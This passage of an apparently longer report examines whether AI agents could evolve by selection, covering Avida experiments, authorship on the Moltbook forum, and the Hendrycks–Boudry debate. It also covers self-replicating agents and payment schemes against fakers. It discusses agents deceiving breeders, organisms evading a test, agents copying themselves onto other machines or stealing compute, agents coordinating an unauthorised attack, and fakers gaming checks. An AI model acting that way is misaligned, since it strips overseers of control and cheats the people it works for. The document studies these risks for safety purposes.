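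In an invented example, four prompts exist after 50 rounds, with counters of 40, 30, 6 and 4, so the mean activity is 20. If the shadow's mean is 18, the two long-lived prompts are little evidence of adaptation, but if it is 5, chance is a poor explanation for how long they lasted.

Bedau and colleagues applied the method to Echo, a simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate. When agents interacted rarely and paid little tax on their resources, activity was about the same as in the shadow, so there was no sign of adaptation. With frequent interaction and a higher tax, activity was well above the shadow's. When mutation was very rare, a single genotype persisted and its counter rose at every step. The same happened in the shadow, so the difference was zero. The surviving founder of Spore.fun would also have a high counter because it was the oldest agent.

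In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) had earlier tried such counters on Evita, a relative of Tierra in which programs cannot use each other's code. Activity in the neutral version was negligible by comparison. Most of the gains in copying speed came at the very beginning of the run, yet activity kept peaking long afterwards. The later peaks came from new genotypes that copied themselves exactly as fast as the old ones. High activity therefore shows that a genotype is good at surviving, but not that its latest mutation made it better.

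A shadow needs only a log of births, deaths and mutations, so an investigator could build one for deployed agents without running the agents. The investigator still has to decide what to count, and counters that follow prompts can miss a trait that spreads through shared notes. Counters also don't show where a successful variant came from, because a prompt improved by a developer will last just as well as one improved by a lucky rewrite.

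### Tracing the lineage and removing the trait

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to trace a trait to its origin and examine its parts. They rewarded organisms for performing nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. An organism that performed it received 32 times as much processing time.

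The most common organism at the end of one run was 344 mutational steps from the ancestor, and EQU had appeared at step 111. Of those first 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. Step 110 was one of the most harmful because it destroyed a simple function called NAND, which had doubled the organism's processing time. Only two organisms ever carried that version of the code, but the next mutation produced EQU.

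The harmful mutation at step 110 was necessary for EQU, though from the lineage alone it looks like one that merely survived because a good mutation followed. When Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the first organism that performed EQU, the organism could no longer perform the function.

A lineage shows whether the carriers of a trait inherited it from a common ancestor or acquired it separately. Separate origins don't rule out selection, since the logic function EQU evolved in 23 of 50 independent populations. But those populations took between 51 and 721 steps to evolve it. If unrelated agents all acquire a behaviour on the same afternoon, a software update or a shared habit from training is a more likely cause than selection.

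To find out what EQU depended on, Lenski and colleagues did what biologists call a knock-out, replacing each of the organism's 60 instructions in turn with one that did nothing. In 35 cases the function disappeared. With agents, an investigator can delete a line from the prompt and compare the survival of otherwise identical copies with and without it. If both groups survive equally well, the line probably spread because it was copied along with something useful. The comparison needs about 390 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% survival.

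Single knock-outs can miss instructions that have a backup. One evolved organism seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, while the shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand took 19. The organism's code was partly redundant, so some instructions appeared unnecessary when removed one at a time. Prompts often contain redundant lines too. If a prompt includes both "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", deleting either line may change nothing, so the investigator should also test deleting both together.

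A designed trait can easily pass the removal test too. A person wrote the automaton's spending tiers, yet it would presumably run out of money sooner without them. Removing a trait can help distinguish an adaptation from a by-product, but finding out whether anyone designed it requires checking the record.

### Changing the environment

Lenski and colleagues also ran 50 populations in which only EQU was rewarded. None evolved it, even though they produced more genotypes on average (21.5 million) than the populations rewarded for all nine functions (12.2 million). When one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded, 34% of populations still evolved EQU, so no particular simpler function was essential.

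An investigator can test an existing trait by removing the suspected pressure and seeing whether the trait declines. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that completed it also damaged something else, so without the reward for EQU it would have been harmful and selection would probably have removed it.

In the hypothetical population that posts just below a platform's rate limit, the platform could lift the limit. If the same agents speed up within an hour, they are responding to what they observe. If posting speeds up only as faster variants replace slower ones, selection is the better explanation. If nothing changes for months, the result is hard to interpret, because the delay may be in code that all the agents share, or selection may have left no faster variants. In the second case, exact copying could preserve the delay even after the limit is gone.

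### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum reserved for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, accounts there were discussing their own consciousness, declaring humanity obsolete and promoting Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans. Li (2026) concluded in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people had driven most of the viral stories, although many readers had taken the accounts' behaviour as emergent.

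The agents did not copy themselves, so their habits could not be emergent adaptations in this report's sense. The posts might be replicators, since about a third of messages were duplicates of viral templates, according to an analysis Li cites. But anyone studying selection among posts first needs to know whether people wrote them.

There was good reason to suspect that humans were behind some of the agents' posts on Moltbook. The security company Wiz found the platform's database open to the public, and the data showed that about 17,000 human accounts operated its claimed 1.5 million agents. The flaw also let people post as any agent, according to the news site 404 Media.

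Li's method relies on the timing of posts. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, and Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly, and that a person prompting it would disrupt that pattern. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CoV of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same mean but a CoV well above 1.

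Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts over fourteen days:

| Posting pattern | Li's classification | Accounts | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five posts | None | 46,094 | 82.4% |
| CoV below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 2.7% |
| CoV from 0.5 to 1 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 5.3% |
| CoV above 1 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 9.6% |

Li's main figures, 15.3% autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. The method classifies about 88% of all accounts ambiguously or not at all. The unclassified share of posts is presumably lower, because most of these accounts posted very little. But 39% of the collected comments had no author name.

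### How good is the timing evidence?

An OpenClaw agent can post irregularly on its own because it decides at each waking whether to post. If it posts at random with probability p each time, its CoV is √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its wakings. An agent that posts at one waking in ten has a CoV of 0.95, so Li would class it as ambiguous even if its owner never intervened. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also found that the timing of web-browsing agents' requests depended more on the system's design than on the type of agent. It measured gaps within a browsing session, so the two cases are only loosely comparable.

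Regular timing doesn't prove independence either. The accounts Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent on a four-hour cycle wakes only six times. Posting several times per waking would make the gaps between posts uneven, so many of these accounts were probably on another schedule, perhaps one set by a script their owners wrote. A person can also write a religion into an agent's personality file and then leave the agent to preach on schedule.

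Li had no set of posts of known origin, and treats a shutdown of the platform as the main validation. Moltbook went offline on 31 January and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But agents with regular timing also needed their owners to reconnect them, and Li writes elsewhere that these agents resumed first. The 36.9% figure also matches an earlier, smaller dataset, while the equivalent figure in the final dataset is 54.8%.

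The shutdown could also have made regular agents look irregular. Li gives its length as 44 hours, but the times listed for its start and end are almost 68 hours apart. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, with twenty such gaps and one of 68 hours, would have a CoV of about 1.9, which counts as human-influenced on Li's scale. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, but not this one. Every account that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it has the long gap in its record, which might explain much of the 87.7%. From 7 to 10 February, a window that excludes the shutdown, 39.3% of accounts posted regularly. Some of that increase occurs because a short window hides irregularity that a longer one would reveal.

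Li's classification changed a lot in five days. The version of 7 February, which required only three posts per account, classed 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. It also reported that irregular accounts more often had owners with no followers and posted more content with signs of human prompting. In the version of 12 February, neither ownership nor content was significantly related to timing.

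### Tracing the viral stories

Li also traced each of six viral themes to the first post that contained matching keywords. None of these posts came from an account with clearly regular timing, but only four of the first authors had posted enough to classify. Since 15.3% of classified accounts were regular, four accounts picked at random would include no regular one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The keywords were also broad (those for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness"), so the first match may have had little to do with the later posts.

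All six themes became rarer after the restart, which Li takes as a sign that most of them had depended on people. Posts hostile to humans fell the most proportionally, from 0.43% to 0.06%. But the phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li attributes that phrase to the platform, Moltbook, whose instruction file suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". This explanation, which came from reading the prompt, is the most convincing of the six.

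The evidence of coordinated commenting is also strong. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the first part of the study, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers a single operator, but the comments were more varied than usual, which could mean there were several.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues studied nine days of the same platform in *Agents in the Wild* and described Crustafarianism as an emergent religion. They asked whether the agents were only reproducing patterns from their training, but they assumed that humans could not post directly and presented no test of human authorship. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more cautious and acknowledges that it did not verify that every account was non-human. The busiest account in that study made 6,384 posts in 15 days,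 or one every 3.4 minutes. Software must have done the posting, but the posting rate doesn't show who chose the subject.

Li gives good reasons not to treat the viral posts as the work of independent agents, but the timing data don't establish that people wrote them.

### The tests applied to the main cases

| Case | Most informative evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra's parasite | Ray traced it to one flipped bit and found that it needs a host | Emergent adaptation |
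| EQU in Avida | Lineage, knock-outs and changed rewards all point to selection | Emergent adaptation that the experimenters wanted |
| Avida organisms that stopped copying during a test | They changed whenever Ofria changed the test, but the account includes no copying rates or code | Probably an emergent adaptation |
| Overload from the Morris worm | The code contains the one-in-seven rule | Design error |
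| Corrupted forms of the NPad virus | Copies inherited the damage, but no counts show one form displacing another | Undecided |
| The Word 97 form of Wazzu.A | Microsoft's converter made the useful change | Designed change that selection may have spread |
| Short answers in the token market | Token use fell in the market but rose in the neutral control | Emergent adaptation |
| Wrong answers in the token market | Accuracy fell with token use, and errors earned nothing extra | By-product |
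| GPT-4o's attacks on the grid | The agents attacked without any earlier selection | Training, reasoning or the prompt |
| Survival of Spore.fun's founder | One of fourteen agents survived, and there was no control | Undecided |
| Spore.fun's trial token launches | Developers wrote the patch | Designed |
| Automaton's frugality | The documentation prescribes it | Designed |
| Caution in EternalSeedBox | Birth rates and average caution point in opposite directions, in a single run | Undecided |
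| Crustafarianism on Moltbook | Timing cannot identify who chose the subject | Undecided between people and models, with no evidence of selection |

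## Will AI agents in the open evolve this way?

All the clear emergent adaptations described so far arose in worlds that researchers built, so the claim that agents will evolve on the open internet is still a prediction. People disagree about it partly over facts and partly over what "selection" and "selfish" mean.

### The case that they will

The best-known argument is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

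He supports the first premise by arguing that agents will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Agents will vary because companies and armies adapt them to different jobs. New agents will resemble old ones because developers, or the agents themselves, copy, edit or imitate what worked before. Some agents will spread further than others because more people adopt them.

Customers do much of this selecting, so it doesn't require agents that copy themselves. In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, and others tell them only to avoid getting caught. The less constrained agents have more options and will generally do better, so they spread. He also compares an agent that is easy to switch off with one so tied into daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance. The second is more likely to still be in use a year later.

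Hendrycks supports the second premise with examples from animals. Lions kill cubs fathered by other males, and cuckoos trick other birds into raising their young. Animals also help each other, for instance when they are related or can expect a favour in return, but he doubts that these mechanisms would make advanced AIs help people.

He expects all this to happen fast, with millions or billions of AI generations in a human lifetime. A billion generations in 80 years would mean one every 2.5 seconds. Software can copy a file in that time, but selection also needs time for one variant to do better than another. Spore.fun's agents went through five generations in about five months, because each had to find buyers for its token before it could breed.

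In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that current trends may soon produce AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls.

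Breeding is already common. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve prompts through repeated variation and selection, and AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. Pilgrim and colleagues' market is another example of breeding, since the experimenters did all the copying. An ecosystem scenario also requires agents that can copy themselves without permission, pass on their differences and find enough resources to make copies faster than they are lost.

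### Dog breeding is selection too

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich conclude that the conditions alone are little help in predicting which traits will spread. Who controls reproduction matters more. A population is domesticated if people decide which individuals breed, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test, today's AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself.

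Critics accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that selection will act on AI, but his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from wild animals, which nobody bred. This is a fair criticism of the argument's logic, so Hendrycks needs a separate reason to think that people will select for selfish agents or lose control of how agents reproduce.

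He does offer one, which is competition. A company that buys the agent with the best results may not know or care how it got them. Boudry and Friederich answer that people who can plan ahead still do the selecting in a market, but concede that many separate decisions can add up to something nobody intended. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, because an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

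Breeders can also get a trait they don't want by rewarding the wrong thing. Pilgrim and colleagues completely controlled reproduction and still ended up with calculators that were usually wrong. So human control is less effective at preventing unwanted traits than the comparison with dogs suggests, especially where nobody checks the work.

Boudry applied the same argument to *Evolvable AI* in a short commentary, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026). In a longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he equates breeder scenarios with domestication and ecosystem scenarios with going feral. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close it is. In his Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes that both sides think the debate about AI risk focuses too much on the point at which machines match human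 intelligence.

### What counts as selfish?

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. This makes his second premise hard to test, because almost anything that spreads can qualify. For example, he writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, though its owner might say it is doing what she bought it to do.

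Boudry and Friederich use a narrower meaning, calling an advanced agent selfish if its unconditional goals include its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, whatever its designers want. They point out that the looser meaning fits even a cocker spaniel, whose genes could be said to manipulate breeders with floppy ears and soft fur.

The narrower meaning is clearer but leaves out many harmful agents. In the worker and copier example, the copier had no goals about its own existence, yet its descendants crowded out the useful work. The title of Ramsey and Tao's 2026 paper, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, also separates selfishness from danger. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, likewise accepts that a virus can do great damage without wanting anything.

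Part of the dispute is about words, because both sides can be right. Selection may favour agents that spread at our expense, as Hendrycks argues, without giving us reason to expect agents that crave survival, which is Boudry and Friederich's point.

It is unclear how long this evolution would take. Boudry thinks millions of rounds of selection in the wild might produce agents with unified drives and an instinct for self-preservation. That timescale may be about right for such complex traits, but simpler ones can spread much sooner. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market replaced only about 50 agents per run, and Tierra's first parasite arose from a single flipped bit.

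### Can breeders see what they are selecting?

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 runs. A developer who tests it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then run it a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

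Boudry replies that dog breeders also selected animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing about genes, though he admits that this carries some risk. The comparison is reassuring about ordinary traits, which a breeder sees every day, but less reassuring about rare ones. Unlike a rare flaw in a dog, a rare flaw in an agent can be present in every copy.

Agents might also hide their flaws. Boudry and Friederich consider an agent that works out what its developers are selecting for and pretends to be docile. They object that such an agent must already be selfish, so the scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They add that for deception to evolve, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without prompting the designers to select against it.

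The circularity objection applies to deliberate pretence but not to the evasion that Charles Ofria reported in Avida, where organisms without goals evolved to pass his test. Ofria responded, as Boudry and Friederich would expect, but he needed several attempts to stop the evasion. Training can also produce the selfishness that they say the argument assumes.

Müller and colleagues worry that AI systems could use deception to gain leverage over people, then use that leverage to gain further abilities, including replication. Boudry answers that a deployed language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone, so what looks like deception is only imitation.

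This is true of a single conversation but may not be true of a product line. If a company keeps the version that users rate highest and trains the next one on its best-rated answers, the next version can inherit a habit of seeming more helpful than it is. Hendrycks lists the appearance of usefulness among the traits that could help an AI spread. Someone could settle this disagreement by finding out how developers choose between versions and how often a misleading answer is rated higher than an honest one.

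Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle. They want regulators to plan for the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, and some experts think society could collapse. Boudry objects that precaution has downsides too, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Neither argument bears on whether agents will evolve. Both sides support the central measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

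### Could agents copy and pay for themselves?

Müller and colleagues cite an experiment published in May 2026 by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, as evidence that the danger is close. Language-model agents had to break into other computers and set up working copies of themselves there. Their success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year.

The computers were weakly defended test machines, so the figure is weak evidence about well-maintained ones. Qu and colleagues' condition for persistence, λ_spawn > λ_takedown, compares how fast new copies appear with how fast people remove them, and the experiment bears only on the first rate. The owner of a compromised server may notice unusual activity or a larger bill. Müller and colleagues say that such copying is not yet a result of evolution. Still, weakly defended machines exist outside laboratories too, and a rise this steep makes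 it unwise to rely on agents being unable to copy themselves.

Copies also need computing power, which somebody has to pay for. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence:

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with tools that a sponsor pays for | Ending the process or revoking its access |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shutting down its host or account, however much money it has |
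| 3 | Start new instances on other hosts | Removing instances faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Change its own strategies, tools and code as well | The same, while its tactics keep changing |

Qu and colleagues argue that the technical parts for level 4 already exist, but they are much less sure that agents can earn a living. In 2025, even leading agents succeeded only about 2.5% of the time on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark based on freelance projects, though newer models may do considerably better. They also point out that agents lose track of long jobs because they build on their own earlier mistakes, and that hardly any benchmark compares what an agent earns with what it spends.

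Running costs are falling. Qu and colleagues cite a model that costs about $1 an hour in some configurations, or about $168 a week if it runs continuously. At that price, the blogging agent whose developer reported earnings of about $200 in a week would have had about $32 left for servers, tools and failed attempts, so saving enough to launch a child agent would have taken a long time.

Crawley and Tanaka describe agents that use stolen access keys or run on other people's computers. These agents don't need to break even because their victims pay most of their costs, but they face a higher risk of removal. In the keeper and copier example, theft would favour fast copying unless the agents were good at staying unnoticed.

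Legitimate agents may remain under human control simply because their developers want the money. Qu and colleagues expect early developers to have all copies share a wallet, or to collect part of each copy's surplus. A developer with a shared wallet can stop the whole lineage from growing by withdrawing the funds. Such agents would be more like livestock than feral animals, at least while the owner paid attention.

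### How many agents would it take?

Whether a population of rogue agents grows may depend on its size. In the independent version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, size makes no difference, because each agent makes its own attempts to gain computing resources. In the collaborative version, all N agents work on one attempt together:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

As before, τ is the length of an attempt and μ is the fraction of agents lost during it. A successful attempt now adds κ agents for every existing one. The chance of success, p(N), rises with group size N, and the population grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ.

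Crawley and Tanaka derive p(N) by treating an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the work by a constant factor, so a group's search depth grows only with the logarithm of its size. They also assume that each increase in depth solves a fixed fraction of the cases that the group still fails. Together, these assumptions give

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

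Here p_ref is the success rate of a group of N_ref agents that someone has tested, and β measures how much the agents gain from working together. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs 20% to grow, and β is 0.035. Doubling the group to 32 raises the success rate only to about 12%. The critical size is 463 agents, so a laboratory that tested 16 would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that any number was safe.

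The critical size is very sensitive to β. It falls to about 86 if β is 0.07 and rises to about 13,400 if β is 0.0175. Nobody has measured β for this kind of task. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has used about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents. They do not claim that any existing population is near the threshold.

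The assumption that losses stay at a constant fraction may also be too pessimistic about defenders, since large groups of intruders are presumably easier to notice than small ones. If κ is 1 and losses start at 20% for 16 agents and rise by only 2 percentage points with each doubling, the population would shrink at every size. But defenders could also become overwhelmed, and then the fraction lost would fall as the group grew.

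The model leaves out selection, which would create another difficulty. A joint success benefits every agent, including any that did not help. A variant that skipped the search could spend its budget on upkeep or extra copies, so it would spread. As it did, the group's chance of success would fall, possibly below the level needed for growth. In Tierra, cheats exploited social programs in much the same way.

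Crawley and Tanaka count both offspring and existing AI systems that join the group, as happened when OpenAI's agents coordinated an unauthorised attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Recruitment can make a group larger and more dangerous without reproduction. It contributes to evolution only if recruits inherit material, such as a prompt or a set of notes, from the agents that recruited them.

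### A replicator made of text files

One proposal is that the likely replicator is a small set of files containing an agent's personality, instructions and memories. Such an agent, sometimes called a personality self-replicator, can run on any sufficiently capable model that reads the files. Its copy needs the files, a scaffold and access to a model, which may belong to somebody else. People who worry about escaping AI often imagine a model that steals its own weights instead.

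A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and would take over four hours to send at 100 megabits per second. An agent stored as a folder with 200 kilobytes of text is a million times smaller and would arrive in a fraction of a second. It could also run without its own data-centre chip, as long as it could charge its model calls to somebody's account with a provider.

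Text files are also better material for evolution than weights, because an agent can easily rewrite them. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never explains where the mutations in AI evolution would come from. For this kind of replicator, they would fairly clearly come from agents rewriting the files.

But dependence on a model is a serious weakness. The provider can close the account, and if many copies use the same provider, it may be able to recognise them by their shared text and remove them together. Moving to an openly available model would avoid this, but then the agent needs hardware again. A line in a file that makes one model cautious could also have no effect on another, so a lineage that changes models may lose the trait that made it successful. The model's training also limits what the files can do, since the model may refuse an instruction even if the agent copied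 it exactly.

The proposal fits what is known about current agents better than theft of weights does. OpenLife's agents planned how a copy of an agent could move to another machine, though none is known to have used the plan. Spore.fun's agents passed on their settings through code that developers had written.

Rana and Singh suggest judging a system by whether it can "become a lineage". They would check for five properties:

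- **Replication:** the system can start new instances by itself.
- **Heredity:** prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next.
- **Variation:** something rewrites, merges or retrains these parts.
- **Selection:** rewards, popularity, market success or evasion affect which versions last.
- **Access:** the system can use browsers, cloud services or other means of acting on the world.

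An ordinary personal agent with a memory and internet access already has much of what it needs to evolve this way. It keeps files, edits them and can act online, and its owner will delete it if it's a nuisance. It usually can't replicate itself, because a person decides whether to start another. If it gained that ability, its copies would inherit its existing files without any change to the model.

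Text also passes easily between unrelated agents. An agent can copy a useful instruction from a forum or from another agent's notes. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection becomes less effective when innovations spread across lineages, because lines of descent become unclear. This is more of a problem for selection among whole agents than for selection among pieces of text, since an instruction that many agents copy becomes common whatever happens to the agent that first had it. Unrelated bacteria also exchange genes, which often helps antibiotic resistance spread faster.

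### When agents redesign themselves

Unlike bacteria, an agent might understand its own instructions well enough to improve them. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory during a single run. An agent could do the same before it copies itself.

Suppose one rewrite in 50 improves an agent's chance of survival. If the agent gives its child a single untested rewrite, the child has a 2% chance of being better off. If the agent instead tries 20 rewrites and can recognise a good one, the chance rises to 33% (1 − 0.98^20). An agent that understood its code could also make several changes together that would be harmful one at a time, and so skip the kind of harmful intermediate step that came before the EQU logic function in Avida.

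Recognising a good rewrite is the hard part, because it takes three months to find out whether a change helps an agent survive for three months. An agent that can't wait that long has to use a quicker measure, such as the first day's income, and will then get better at whatever raises that measure. Qu and colleagues report that self-improvement can also damage abilities an agent already had, and they call reliable self-modification an open problem. If half of an agent's redesigned copies fail to work, it has to make twice as many to keep up with a rival that copies itself exactly.

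An agent that redesigns itself changes the direction of its evolution as well as the speed, because it can aim at something other than leaving more copies. Boudry and Friederich therefore argue that agents in control of their own development would not evolve blindly. Such agents might choose their new features by explicit criteria, as a breeder does.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) divides the process between programs, which determine the kinds of successor they are likely to design, and people, who decide which programs receive computing power. People would be choosing among designs they had not created, but they would still ultimately control which lineages grew. They would lose that control if agents could earn or steal their own computing power.

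Selection can still act between lineages when agents plan their own changes. Suppose 99 agents redesign themselves to do better work for their owners, and one redesigns itself to leave more copies. All of these changes are deliberate, but most agents will eventually descend from the one that aimed to leave more copies, unless good work leads the other 99 to multiply at least as fast.

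## What makes selection favour useful agents?

Good work makes a lineage grow only if the earnings pay for copies. In the worker and copier example, workers outcompete copiers when r, the growth that a full budget of work produces, is above 1. An operator can try to raise r, stop agents from passing on their differences, or control who makes copies. Each remedy has drawbacks for legitimate users, and most remedies also favour a new trait.

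### Exact copies and empty memories

If an operator keeps the prompt in a file that agents cannot edit, copies it exactly and starts each new agent with an empty memory, some agents may still outlast others, but every new copy starts out the same. Heritability (h²) is then zero, and so is the response to selection.

Partial measures only slow the change. In the earlier example of a platform that suspended fast posters, an h² of 0.4 meant that the next generation made 4 fewer posts per hour. If the operator cuts h² to 0.1, for instance by letting agents pass on customer records but not their own instructions, the drop is 1 post per hour. The population then needs about four times as many generations to change by the same amount.

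Exact copying has to start early because, although it prevents new copiers from arising, it also protects existing ones from errors that might have disabled them. An operator whose population is already mixed would first have to choose one version and restart every agent from it.

This remedy disadvantages users whose agents learn on the job. An agent that has spent three months learning how a shop's customers describe their problems cannot pass that knowledge to its copy. People also have to find every mistake in the prompt themselves, and all the copies share each mistake until someone finds it. Without inherited memory, selection favours information that survives elsewhere, such as notes on a shared drive that new agents read, so the notes can evolve even though the prompts cannot.

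Rana and Singh propose a less drastic approach, in which developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools and model changes, and release only signed versions that they can revoke. The records would let a developer find and shut down every agent that inherited a bad edit, though they don't stop a harmful variant from spreading.

### Paying for checked work

Whether payment favours workers depends partly on who keeps the money. Suppose $200 buys either one copy or a week of work. If the week's work earns $300 and all of it goes into more copies, r is 1.5 and selection favours workers. If the owner takes half of the $300 as profit, r falls to 0.75 and selection favours copiers, even though the customers are just as satisfied. An owner who wants to take that much has to limit copying in some other way.

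Free starting money can also undo the effect of payment. If a copy costs $200 and the operator gives each new agent $300, a lineage gains $100 with every copy and can grow without earning anything. It is safer to make the parent provide its child's starting money.

Payment must also depend on the quality of the work, because r counts money for bad work too. Consider a faker that spends a tenth of its budget on an imitation of the work and the rest on copying. A check catches the imitation with probability q, in which case the faker earns nothing. The growth factors per step are:

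- Worker: 1.5 + 0.5r
- Faker: 1.9 + 0.5r(1 − q)

Workers outgrow fakers when r × q is above 0.8, where q is the share of imitations the operator catches. At r = 1.2, workers outgrow copiers, but they outgrow fakers only if the operator catches more than two-thirds of the imitations. So r above 1 is enough for selection to favour workers only where faking is difficult or checks are good.

Fines reduce how much checking is needed. If a faker that fails a check also loses the price of one copy, catching just over a quarter of imitations is enough. But a bankrupt agent can't pay a fine, so the operator needs a deposit. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could require self-funding agents to carry insurance or post a bond. This would exclude some honest agents with little money, and customers would pay for the checks.

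Paying for verified work can favour agents that create the need for it. Hendrycks recounts the story of a dog in Paris that received a steak in 1908 for saving a child from the Seine. The dog later began pushing children in so that it could rescue them, and every rescue was real. Similarly, if a customer pays a software agent for each repair, variants that leave new faults behind will get more work. Paying for each month without a fault would remove this advantage, but honest agents would have to wait longer to be paid.

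Customers may also prefer agents with a long record, so that a better newcomer never gets a chance. *Economy of Minds* (2026) addresses this problem in a system where language-model agents compete in auctions and gain wealth when they contribute to successful results. The system deletes agents whose wealth becomes negative. A new agent always wins the first auction for which it is eligible, so it gets at least one trial before competition determines whether it survives.

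### Charging for what an agent holds

In the hypothetical shared quota, a charge for every request claimed penalised agents that claimed too many. A charge only for requests used would not remove the advantage of claiming too many, because an agent that claimed 30 and used 10 would be charged the same as neighbours that also used 10.

Some legitimate users have good reason to hold spare capacity, such as a hospital's scheduling agent that may need it only a few times a year. A holding charge makes that reserve expensive and favours agents that keep none. Those agents look efficient on ordinary days but may all fail during the same rush. A platform could charge less for reserves that others may use until the holder needs them.

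Usage charges don't affect an agent that does nothing. Hu and Fangting point out that an agent on a blockchain freezes when its wallet is empty, and anyone can revive it decades later by adding money. Bankruptcy therefore doesn't permanently remove any variant. Charging rent for the agent's stored files would do that if the platform deleted them once the rent ran out, but an owner who merely forgot to pay would lose the agent and its records.

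### When the check becomes the target

The usual objection to all such schemes is Goodhart's law. As Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, optimising for a proxy tends to weaken the proxy's connection with the system's purpose. If operators keep the agents that pass a check, they will get agents that are good at passing it. Ofria got this result when he screened organisms for slow copying.

Checks can still be useful, though the objection is a good reason not to trust any single measure. Selection favours the variant that grows faster, so a check only has to make faking less profitable than working. If a convincing imitation in the faker example took 40% of the budget instead of 10%, the operator would need to catch only one imitation in six at r = 1.2.

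Repeating a check catches more fakers if the check varies. If a test catches a fifth of fakers and the same imitations pass every time, ten repetitions still catch only a fifth. If each test examines something different and the results are independent, ten tests catch 89%. But repeated testing also fails more honest workers. If each test wrongly fails 1% of them, ten tests fail nearly 10%, so their owners need a way to appeal.

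The accuracy market, which posed a new problem every round and checked every answer, supports this reply. However, a calculator can check arithmetic instantly, while checking legal advice or research depends on somebody's judgement, and an answer that persuades the checker may do better than a correct one. A customer could hold back part of the payment until the results are known, which would make faking less profitable but also put agents with small reserves at a disadvantage.

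### Approval, caps and lifetimes

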